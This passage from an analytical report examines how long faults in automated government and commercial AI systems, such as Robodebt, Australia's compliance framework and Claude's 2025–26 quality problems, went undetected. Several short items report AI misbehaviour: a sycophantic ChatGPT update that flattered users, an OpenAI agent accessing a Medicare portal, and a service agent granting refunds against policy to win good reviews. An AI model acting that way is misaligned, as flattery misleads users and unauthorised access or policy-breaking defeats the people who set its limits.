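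Michigan refunded about $21 million, but this could not make up for other harm that followed an accusation, such as a bankruptcy or a lost job offer. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue for damages over the violation of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later.

MiDAS also made errors in claimants' favour. Michigan Capitol Confidential describes a later 20-month audit in which state auditors found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time. The agency might have missed the chance to assess another $840 million. The auditors blamed incorrect programming. Under the incentive theory, organisations mainly discover the errors that cost them money, so the agency should have found this one first. This is only one case, and an assessed penalty isn't the same as money collected, but it suggests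 that an agency without a working check can miss its own losses.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework: one word in the law

Jobseekers in Australia must attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks to receive benefits. Since July 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has governed the penalties for those who don't. The employment department, DEWR, is responsible for the framework, and Services Australia decides on the penalties. Jobseekers get demerit points for missed tasks, and those with enough points enter a "penalty zone", where the first failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two. After a third, the agency cancels the payment, and the person has to go four weeks without payment and apply again. The framework's stated purpose was to penalise only people who persistently failed to meet the requirements without a good reason, while protecting the most vulnerable.

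In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the penalty law. Under the old law, a penalty was mandatory once an official found that someone in the penalty zone had no reasonable excuse. Under the new law, the official also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate in that person's circumstances. Neither agency changed the software, so when an official rejected an excuse and recorded the failure, the system still cancelled the payment automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that these cancellations were unlawful.

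In this case, nobody removed a human check. Parliament added one, and the software left no place for it.

Services Australia nearly caught the problem a year before the law took effect. In April 2021 its staff read a draft of the bill, asked what removing "must" would mean, and wrote that it was critically important to meet DEWR about this and other points. DEWR answered that the bill was meant to support existing practice, and Services Australia raised no further concern. Within DEWR, the policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked. The lawyers assumed the policy team understood the amendment, and did not consider its effect on automatic cancellations.

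Both agencies had quality checks, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman explains why these could not have found the fault. Services Australia had a system for identifying decisions that legislation did not support, but its staff believed automatic cancellation was lawful, so a cancellation that followed the old rule looked correct to them. A check on whether decisions follow a rule cannot show that the rule is out of date. The claims office's test set had the same weakness when the insurer began covering fences.

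Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, 17 months after the change, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. By then, 985 cancellations had affected 964 people. If they were spread evenly over the 27 months between the change and the pause, roughly 350 came after the lawyers' warning. The Ombudsman concluded that DEWR should have carried the risk itself instead of passing it to jobseekers.

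DEWR decided in September 2024 to pause cancellations under a second provision, which applied to people who failed to get back in touch within four weeks, but the system cancelled another 45 people's payments between October and December.

#### Did years of changes pull the software away from the law?

This was only partly a case of a system drifting from its original purpose. The unlawful cancellations happened because the software was not updated when the law changed. In work on data streams, this is called concept drift, since the same case file now required a different decision. It was not practical drift, because officials followed the written procedure, which was out of date.

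The software did have other faults, and DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine them. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traced most of the problems to the original design in 2018, when DEWR badly translated the law into program logic. Years of hurried patches made them worse. Staff wrote exceptions directly into the code, often without asking policy or legal colleagues, and nobody kept a document linking each rule to the law behind it. Some interviewees doubted that anyone could predict the full effect of a patch.

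Deloitte compared 368 of the system's business rules with the code and with the law or policy. It found 83 fully met, 192 partly met and 62 not met, and for 31 it found no evidence either way. These figures are rough because, as Deloitte admits, the poor documentation made the matching subjective. A partly met rule also does not necessarily harm anyone. The report needs some care as a source, since Deloitte reissued it to correct faulty citations and an inaccurate summary of the Amato case, and its timeline still places the 2022 amendment in 2021. Its main conclusion has better support, because DEWR told the Ombudsman that the law had not been properly translated into the system in either the 2018 launch or the 2022 changes.

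The individual software errors illustrate both causes. One error, present since 2018, kept people in the penalty zone for too long. A second, which followed a policy change in December 2020, had the same effect, and together they affected 1,165 people. DEWR fixed both in August and September 2023 but introduced a third error in the process, which led to 99 wrongful penalties for 73 people. A fourth error, present since the launch, sent people into the penalty zone before officials had finished assessing whether they could meet their obligations. It affected 88 people and went undetected until May 2024.

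According to Deloitte, the first two errors went undetected for five years, but the Ombudsman reports that DEWR's own IT staff found the first in April 2020 and the second in June 2021. The department's assurance staff came across the wrongful penalties only in July 2023, and the repair followed within weeks. DEWR's IT staff had therefore known for more than three years about a fault that was costing jobseekers money, and the department had left it in place.

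Deloitte counts 1,326 people affected by these errors and calculates an error rate below 0.01%, which it considers too low to justify suspending the whole framework. The rate is this low apparently because the calculation counts every jobseeker in every month for five years, about 38 million cases, most of which involved no penalty. It also includes only errors that DEWR had detected and leaves out the unlawful cancellations, although every cancellation under the amended provision was unlawful.

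#### What the lookback could repair

DEWR contacted the people affected in June 2025, more than three years after the first unlawful cancellation. It decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payment if an official had considered their circumstances at the time. Reviewers therefore had to work out what an official would have decided, although no official had made that judgement. Deloitte had found no record of human decision-making in the files it received, so the reviewers had little evidence to work from.

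By 1 December 2025 DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, and 604 had received a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman judged this unfair because it asked people to find three-year-old evidence to correct the government's mistake. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service, and 24% of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

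In Robodebt, the government cancelled every debt that involved income averaging, whatever the person might really have owed. DEWR could have done the same here by repaying everyone four weeks' benefit, which would have cost about A$1.4 million at the average it actually paid. It chose instead to review each case, so people waited longer.

The total may also rise, because the Ombudsman noted concerns about the second provision, under which the framework cancelled far more payments. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, puts the number at more than 80,000 in a single year before the pause. It also reports that DEWR announced on 19 October 2026 that cancellations would resume a week later, while members of the department's own reference group said it had not answered their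 questions.

### HMRC: a fault that lasted months

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit, which normally stops when a family leaves the country for more than eight weeks. In 2025 it extended a programme that used Home Office travel records to find claimants who had gone abroad and not come back. The records were incomplete. A family that flew out of Belfast and returned through Dublin appeared to have left for good, because there are no routine passport checks at the Irish land border.

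During a pilot, HMRC had compared the travel records with payroll tax records, which show whether a parent still has a job in the UK. It dropped that comparison when it expanded the programme. By late October 2025, when the Guardian and the Belfast news site The Detail reported on the pattern, HMRC had suspended payments to about 23,500 families, thousands of whom had never moved away. The fault had lasted a few months at most when HMRC apologised, began reviewing the cases and brought the payroll comparison back. It also promised to give parents a month to respond before stopping their payments.

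Several things probably made the difference. A parent at home with her children knows at once that she hasn't emigrated, and doesn't need old payslips or a lawyer to see the mistake. But the jobseekers whose payments DEWR cancelled did miss appointments, and few of them could have known that Parliament had changed a word in the law. HMRC also stopped thousands of payments within a short time, and many of the affected families lived in one region with its own newsrooms, while DEWR's unlawful cancellations came to about 36 a month across Australia. Finally, HMRC still had the records that would settle most cases, and had used them before.

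Visibility can't be the whole explanation, though. Robodebt's victims also knew that their debts were wrong, and newspapers were widely reporting their stories within two years of the pilot. HMRC admitted its mistake within days of the first reports, whereas the Australian government defended averaging for three more years. The Australian government had much more to lose than an agency admitting that a family lives in Belfast, because conceding that averaging was unlawful meant giving up the whole scheme and refunding hundreds of millions of dollars.

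### Unknown faults and ignored ones

Some of these faults lasted because nobody knew about them, and others because the people who knew could not get anyone to act. The table gives the dates for each.

| Fault | First wrong decision | Organisation recognised it | Time to discovery | Errors stopped | Who knew earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, income averaging | Early 2015 | November 2019 | Nearly 5 years | November 2019 | Government lawyers from 2014, then claimants and tribunal members |
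| MiDAS, automatic fraud findings | October 2013 | August 2015 | 22 months | August 2015 | Claimants, their lawyers and appeal judges |
| Targeted Compliance Framework, unlawful cancellations | April 2022 | September 2023 | 17 months | July 2024 | Nobody, though Services Australia asked about the wording in 2021 |
| Same framework, first software error | July 2018 | April 2020 (IT staff) or July 2023 (assurance staff) | 21 months or 5 years | August to September 2023 | IT staff, for over three years before the repair |
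| Same framework, fourth software error | July 2018 | May 2024 | 5 years 10 months | June 2024 | Nobody |
| HMRC, child benefit | Mid-2025 | Late October 2025 | A few months | Late 2025 | Parents, as soon as the payments stopped |

The two dates for the first software error show that time to discovery is hard to measure. If one technician knows about a fault but nobody with the power to stop the system does, the organisation has not recognised it in any useful sense. By that standard, the fault in Robodebt took nearly five years to discover. If one informed lawyer were enough, it would count as discovered before the scheme began.

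Undetected errors and ignored warnings need different remedies. The fourth software error went unnoticed for almost six years, and DEWR repaired it about a month after finding it. Testing a few penalty cases against the law in 2018 might have saved most of that time. More testing would not have helped with Robodebt, because lawyers and tribunal members had already given the right answer. They needed the power to halt the scheme, or at least a way to reach someone who had it. The first software error is also an exception to the pattern that *When Errors Become Narratives* reported, in which detection took far longer than repair. DEWR's IT staff took 21 months to find it, and the department took another 40 to fix it.

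These cases do not show how common such faults are. Only scandals get inquiries, and faults that an agency quietly corrects are left out of the record, as they are from published lists of AI incidents. The times in the table are therefore almost certainly longer than is typical for faults that organisations have found. The table also omits faults that nobody has found yet, some of which may be older than any it includes.

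The software errors in the Australian framework are a slightly fairer sample, because DEWR's own staff found them and nobody would have opened an inquiry over 88 people. Four of the errors have known starting dates, and staff found two of these after about six months, one after 21 months and one after 70 months. All four come from a single system in poor condition, so they can't represent government software in general, but staff found two of them much sooner than the public scandals came to light.

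## Incident reports from companies and AI laboratories

Companies seldom face a royal commission, so most public knowledge of faults in their AI systems comes from accounts they chose to publish. Regulators' files and news stories fill a few gaps. The better accounts have one advantage over the government cases, because engineers log each change to a system and can often date the start of a fault to the day.

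### Three faults behind Claude's answers

One of the most detailed accounts comes from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the servers and software that run Claude made some of its answers worse in August and September 2025.

The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how requests were shared among servers (load balancing), which unintentionally sent far more of them to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up questions tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got bad answers repeatedly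 while others saw nothing unusual.

A configuration error on 25 August put Thai or Chinese words in some English answers and obvious syntax errors in some code.

The fault in choosing words had a longer history, going back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next word on one type of chip and added a workaround. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), they fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a different bug, in the compiler that translates code for those chips, which sometimes produced completely wrong candidates for the next word, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. As with the insurer's repair-price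 tool, a sensible correction did damage because something else had come to depend on the old error.

Users began complaining of a decline in Claude's responses in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Its own tests had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

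A rough calculation shows why a test could miss misrouting that affects few requests. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80% of them right. If misrouting affects 0.8% of the questions and halves the model's accuracy on those, the expected score falls by 0.32 points, to about 79.7%. Chance alone typically moves such a score by 1.3 points. The test would need about 62,500 questions before the drop was twice the typical chance movement. At 16% misrouting, the score would drop by 6.4 points, which would be easy to see, but only if the test questions went through the same load balancer as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

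The complaints also contradicted each other. Misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service or 0.0004% on Google's, so many customers who used Claude through those services could accurately report no problems. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not reported, so the engineers could not examine many of the bad answers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

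The first public notices understated the problem, which makes early notices a poor source for how long a fault lasted. By 9 September, Anthropic's status page listed two faults and gave 4 September as the end of the routing fault, as Willison (2025) recorded at the time. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the affected models. The full account of 17 September described three faults and showed that the routing fix of 4 September did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, or Amazon's until 18 September.

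### The same company, seven months later

Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations, but in spring 2026 its users again noticed a decline in quality before its tests detected it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, mainly in Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code did before answering, because long pauses had made the program look frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly weaker results but much shorter waits. Anthropic accepted this trade-off and explained the change in a message in the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most of them kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. The company had misjudged how much users would mind the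 decline, and it reversed the change on 7 April. For businesses that relied on Claude Code, the March change was a harmful provider update.

A change Anthropic made on 26 March contained a bug. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but the software cleared it at every later step, so the agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes made the bug hard for staff to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most of their sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

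On 16 April, Anthropic told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the change on 20 April. This is the only one of the six problems with Claude that an evaluation clearly identified, and Anthropic ran that evaluation because of the earlier complaints.

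Press coverage is a poor guide to these dates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on the complaints on 14 April, after Anthropic had reversed two of the changes and before it made the third. Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April.

The investigation produced a little evidence on whether AI can check AI. Anthropic gave the faulty code from 26 March to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 missed it. Catalini and colleagues assume that AI systems share blind spots, but these two models from the same company did not share this one. The test covered a single bug that the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise in ordinary use.

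### A drug monitor that missed thefts

Erlanger Baroness, the largest hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, used Sentri7, a program that incorporates AI and is made by the Dutch company Wolters Kluwer. Hospitals use such programs as a check on staff, comparing the drugs they take from electronic cabinets with the drugs that patients receive and flagging possible theft.

*At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, a KFF Health News article published by CBS News, draws on a disciplinary order from the state's nursing board. A nurse anaesthetist admitted that in March 2025 he began taking fentanyl left over from operations. He used it once or twice a week at first and daily by June. Around 30 June, co-workers saw him slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed on duty. He failed a drug test and the hospital fired him.

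The hospital audited his records only after that. It found about five occasions when Sentri7 had failed to flag missing drugs. It also found mismatches between drugs dispensed and leftovers recorded as waste, which the software should have flagged too. By the nurse's own account, he probably stole drugs several dozen times, so the five missed flags can't account for all the thefts. Some of the others may not show up in the records, because if a nurse records leftover fentanyl as discarded and then keeps it, the dispensing and waste records still agree.

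Nobody has established why the software failed. According to the order, Sentri7 was in an "initial learning phase" at the hospital. A Wolters Kluwer executive, speaking generally, said the software has no such phase because the company trains it on nine to twelve months of past data. One specialist suspected user error, since leftover drugs are among the best-known targets for theft. A pharmacist at Johns Hopkins Medicine thought such programs worked less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently than in emergency rooms.

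An earlier study had made the software look very reliable. In 2022, researchers ran it on two years of data from ten hospitals to look for 22 nurses who had stolen drugs. It found all 22, from one week to 18 months sooner than people had. The lead author worked for the company that then owned the software. A more basic limitation is that people had already caught all 22 nurses, so the test couldn't show how many thieves both the staff and the software would miss.

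The case became public almost by accident, when state officials released the order in a routine batch of disciplinary records in December 2025. American hospitals have to report stolen drugs confidentially to the Drug Enforcement Administration, but they don't have to mention the monitoring software. Three experts told KFF Health News that they had never seen such a failure publicly documented. An Erlanger spokesperson said the hospital's lawyers were debating "whether this is something we want to talk about at all", and the hospital then declined to comment.

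### People who read the output

At Erlanger and Anthropic, people noticed the problem before any automatic check detected it. The personal-assistant system in *When Errors Become Narratives* had 22 silent failures, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. There too, a person reading the output found roughly 70% of them. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none, partly because a fault that a test caught at once would not have counted as silent.

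In another incident, error messages got into the material for the system's nightly digest, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist. Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, and a reader who knew nothing about the company would have had no reason to doubt the analysis. Sixty-seven of the system's 827 governance checks could not have caught this, because they had been running empty code for months and always passed.

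### Faults in other people's systems

If an AI agent enters someone else's system and the owner doesn't notice, the owner depends on the agent's developer to report it. An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. It therefore took OpenAI between 44 and 74 days to discover the access, and at least ten more days to tell the government.

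Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that incidents had occurred during its own tests from April onwards, and Google confirmed in September that an incident had occurred in May. These gaps, of up to four and five months respectively, are upper limits on how long discovery took, since each company may have known for some time before saying so publicly.

Other faults came to light much faster. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, although some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. After the release, millions of people could recognise the change from a few replies. In March 2026, data was exposed at Meta for two hours. Large companies keep security staff on call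 for exposed data, which probably helped.

In the table, a dash marks a missing date or cause. Where only the date of a repair or an announcement is known, the time to discovery is an upper limit.

| Fault | Began | First signal | Recognised (time to discovery) | Disclosed | How found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Early August | Late August to 4 September (3 to 4 weeks) | By 9 September 2025 | User complaints |
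| Claude, stray characters | 25 August 2025 | Late August | By 2 September (up to 8 days) | 17 September 2025 | User complaints |
| Claude, wrong choice of words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Late August | By 4 September (up to 10 days); Opus 3 by 12 September | By 9 September 2025 | Investigation after complaints |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Soon after the change | By 7 April (up to 34 days) | At launch; as a mistake on 23 April 2026 | User complaints |
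| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | — | By 10 April (up to 15 days) | 23 April 2026 | User complaints |
| Claude Code, word limits | 16 April 2026 | — | By 20 April (up to 4 days) | 23 April 2026 | Broader evaluation |
| Erlanger, missed thefts | March 2025 | About 30 June 2025 | After 30 June 2025 (at least 3 months) | December 2025 | Co-workers, then an audit |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | — | August 2026 (6 to 11 weeks) | 10 September 2026, to the government | — |
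| Anthropic, test incidents | April 2026 | — | By July 2026 (up to 4 months) | July 2026 | — |
| Google, test incident | May 2026 | — | By September 2026 (up to 5 months) | September 2026 | — |
| OpenAI, sycophantic update | 25 April 2025 | Before release, from testers | By 28 April (up to 3 days) | April 2025 | User feedback |
| Meta, data exposure | March 2026 | — | Within 2 hours | — | — |

Most of these times are far shorter than those in the government cases. Claude's users see the output immediately, many can judge it, and they can compare their experiences publicly. Anthropic could also undo a change without admitting it had broken the law. The insurer's customers have none of these advantages, so its 150 days are not implausible compared with Anthropic's 30.

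### The drinks maker with too many cans

Virtuwise's blog post *The Quiet Catastrophe* describes a drinks manufacturer that produced far too many cans after its AI system failed to recognise their holiday labels. The story comes from an article by Barbara Booth for the business broadcaster CNBC.

The story is plausible, since a system that judges stock by recognising labels might take a full warehouse for an empty one and order another production run. But the blog post gives no company name, date or time to discovery, and it traces the story no further than the news article. Until the manufacturer comes forward, outsiders can't check whether anyone overlooked an alarm or how long the overproduction lasted. The same post mentions a customer service agent that gave refunds against company policy because refunds brought good reviews. This would be a clear example of drift from the original purpose,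 but the evidence has the same gaps.

In September 2025, Starbucks gave its North American shops an AI tool that counted milk and syrup when staff scanned the shelves with a tablet. Engadget's *Starbucks abandons its AI inventory tool after only nine months*, citing Reuters, reports that the tool often miscounted items and confused similar types of milk. Starbucks' own promotional video showed the tool missing a bottle of peppermint syrup.

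Head office took at most nine months to accept that the tool was not worth keeping. That figure doesn't measure how long the errors took to discover, because staff standing in front of the shelf could see the right answer.

### Bajaj's count of silent failures

Single cases can't show what share of failures are silent. Bajaj tried to measure that share, starting with a formal definition of evaluation blindness. A failing system exhibits it if a measurement, such as an error rate or a test score, stays within the range it has when the system is healthy, up to a set tolerance, and no other installed signal leaves its own healthy range.

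Bajaj writes δ = 1 if at least one measurement reveals the failure and δ = 0 if none does. Further measurements could raise δ from 0 to 1 if the blindness is incidental, but not if it is structural. By this standard, the blindness to Claude's stray characters was incidental, and Anthropic has since added a test for them. Erlanger may have had both kinds of blindness. The five missed flags were in data the hospital already held, but comparing records could not have revealed a theft that left the records in agreement.

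Whether blindness is structural or incidental depends on what counts as an available signal. Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in a widely used code library for training language models. Training appeared normal even though part of the calculation was wrong, and a contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification. Anyone could have read that specification, so if documents count as signals, the blindness was incidental.

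Bajaj collected 50 incidents and excluded 14 that were composites of anonymised cases. Of the remaining 36, 19 (53%) were silent. These were 8 of the 13 safety and compliance failures, 4 of the 10 failures at the boundary between a model and the software around it, 2 of the 4 cases in which the model's behaviour drifted, and all 5 evaluation failures. Without the evaluation failures, the figure is 14 of 31, or 45%.

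The choice of cases is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. One of the failures of evaluation is a benchmark study in which test questions had leaked into the training data, not a company making wrong decisions about customers. The public sources include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software. Even if Bajaj had drawn the 36 cases at random from all failures, the true share could plausibly lie between 37% and 68%. The cases were hand-picked, so the real uncertainty is greater.

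Bajaj also uses "silent" inconsistently. The paper defines a silent failure as one that people discover weeks to months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. If more than half the incidents met that definition, the median time to detection would be at least weeks, but Bajaj gives it as 72 hours. In practice the label seems to mean only that no alert fired, so the 53% is very weak evidence of how long failures last.

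A second rater, Pandey, sorted 20 of the incidents into Bajaj's classes and agreed with Bajaj on every one. He did not check whether each failure was silent, so the 53% is based on Bajaj's judgement alone. This matters more than his connection with Bajaj, who cites a paper of his and discloses the connection in the acknowledgments. That paper, *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026), describes seven kinds of failure in unnamed production systems. In one, a failing service supplied old or default values in place of customer data, and the system wrongly approved requests while its logs showed no failures. Pandey reports delays of several days to several weeks before failures were detected.

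The paper contains other slips. One entry in its reference list has the identifier of *When Errors Become Narratives* but a different title and four other authors. Bajaj also proposes a failure budget, a limit on failures per 1,000 requests that gives severe failures more weight. In the worked example, a credit system has weighted failures of 5 in 100,000 requests against a limit of 1 per 1,000. That is 5% of the budget, but the paper reports 50% and includes a warning. None of these slips affects the count of 19 in 36, but they are reason enough to check the underlying list, which Bajaj has published, before quoting the count.

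### Which failures companies report

Anthropic published both of its accounts after weeks of complaints from users. The table probably leaves out faults that companies found before users did and repaired without announcing them. Apart from the hospital, every organisation in the table is a large technology company reporting on its own products or tests. The table includes no insurer, bank or employer that used somebody else's model to make decisions about people, although this is where wrong decisions could most easily build up unnoticed.

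Silent faults are especially likely to go unreported. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that use several model providers, has only two entries for silent faults. According to the paper, the number is low because most organisations have nothing in place to detect such faults, so the faults rarely reach bug trackers or postmortems.

Published accounts could greatly understate the share of faults that are silent, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose companies have 100 loud faults, such as outages, and 100 silent ones. Customers notice the loud faults, and the companies publish accounts of 20. The companies only ever discover 30 of the silent faults, and publish accounts of three. Silent faults then make up 3 of the 23 published accounts, or 13%, although they were half of all faults.

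A collection based on court files could err in the other direction, because an hour-long outage rarely leads to a lawsuit, while a wrong decision that harms someone for months may well lead to one. Bajaj's 36 cases come from company postmortems, courts, regulators and the press. The two biases work in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so the 53% figure could be too high or too low.

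## Measurements of deployed systems over time

Researchers can reduce the bias in published accounts of failures by choosing a system to measure before they know how well it performs. Several groups have done this with forecasting models, a hospital warning system and language models that organisations rent from a supplier.

### Do models get worse with age?

A trained model stays the same while the conditions around it change. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) called the resulting loss of quality "AI aging" and measured how common it is. They used 32 datasets, covering flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They tested four standard types of model on each dataset, from linear regression to a neural network, for a total of 128 combinations.

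For each combination they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some later date. The researchers then compared the errors:

relative error = mean squared error on the later data / mean squared error at the time of training

The mean squared error is the average of the squared prediction errors. If a model's predictions of waiting times were typically off by 10 minutes when it was new, a relative error of 2 means that they are now typically off by about 14 minutes.

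Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset they tested in a simulation. This much-repeated figure doesn't mean that 91% of the AI systems in use get worse. The paper gives no cut-off for degradation, so a slight rise in error may count the same as a collapse. Of the 32 datasets, 26 cover airports or shares, so many of the combinations are closely related. However, the researchers chose data without sudden changes, which probably made degradation less likely.

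In the clinic and weather data, some models' errors stayed almost the same for several years, even though the number of patients was falling. On one dataset, a regression stayed accurate while a neural network trained on the same data worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply. Data drift is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model needs retraining. Average error can also be misleading, because in some cases it stayed low while individual predictions became much less reliable.

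The paper recommends measuring a live model's errors as often as possible and alerting users when the errors grow too large. That is good advice for a model that forecasts flight delays, because the airline knows the true delay within hours and the forecast doesn't affect it. Few organisations that make decisions about people can find out the true outcome so easily.

### A sepsis warning that hospitals adopted before outsiders tested it

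Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment improves a patient's chance of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

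The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but in Michigan it was only 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, and only about one in eight of those alerts was right. Doctors were already treating many of the 843 patients with sepsis it did find, and only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time.

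According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the gap came mainly from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect have sepsis, so the Michigan researchers left out alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about definitions. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study.

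About three years passed between the model's release and this test. The study contains no evidence that the model had drifted, and the model may have been this weak in Michigan from the first day. Results differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could find out how well the model worked there only by testing it on its own patients.

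Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently in the background. The new version did better at every site, so the poor results of 2021 don't describe Epic's current product.

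The sepsis model still needs local testing. Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Staff had to check between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

Even the 60% figure overstates the model's performance at Michigan. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model gave advance warning in about 42% of all cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

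In August 2025, four years after the critical study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, according to figures from Epic. Some of them may have tested it and found that it worked for their patients, but the figures don't show whether any did. Neither study measured whether missed alerts led to deaths.

### When a decision hides its own outcome

A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, even if researchers disagree about when it began, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications a month for two-year loans. Its supplier updates the scoring model, which becomes too strict with people who have irregular incomes.

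| Applicants | When the lender learns the outcome | Per month before the update | Per month after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repay | After up to two years | 760 | 665 |
| Approved, default | Months into the loan | 40 | 35 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | Never | 140 | 145 |
| Refused, would have repaid | Never | 60 | 155 |

The lender can measure accuracy only among the people it approved. Of those, 95% repay both before the update (760 of 800) and after it (665 of 700). Wrongful refusals have risen from 60 to 155 a month, and the share of correct decisions has fallen from 90% to 81%, but the lender would have to see all four groups to know this. It can see that its approval rate has dropped from 80% to 70%, but a weaker economy could have the same effect.

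Even the 95% for the new version arrives late, because the first loans made under it take two years to finish.

In medicine, a prediction can also change the outcome. Ansari, Baur and Admon explain in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) why a successful model can appear to be failing. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 50 of whom would fall seriously ill without treatment. Doctors act on the alerts and prevent 30 of those illnesses. The records then show 20 ill patients among the 100, so the alerts appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 50%. More effective treatment would lower that figure further.

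Ansari and colleagues derive a correction:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − (change in the illness rate due to the model / share of patients with an alert)

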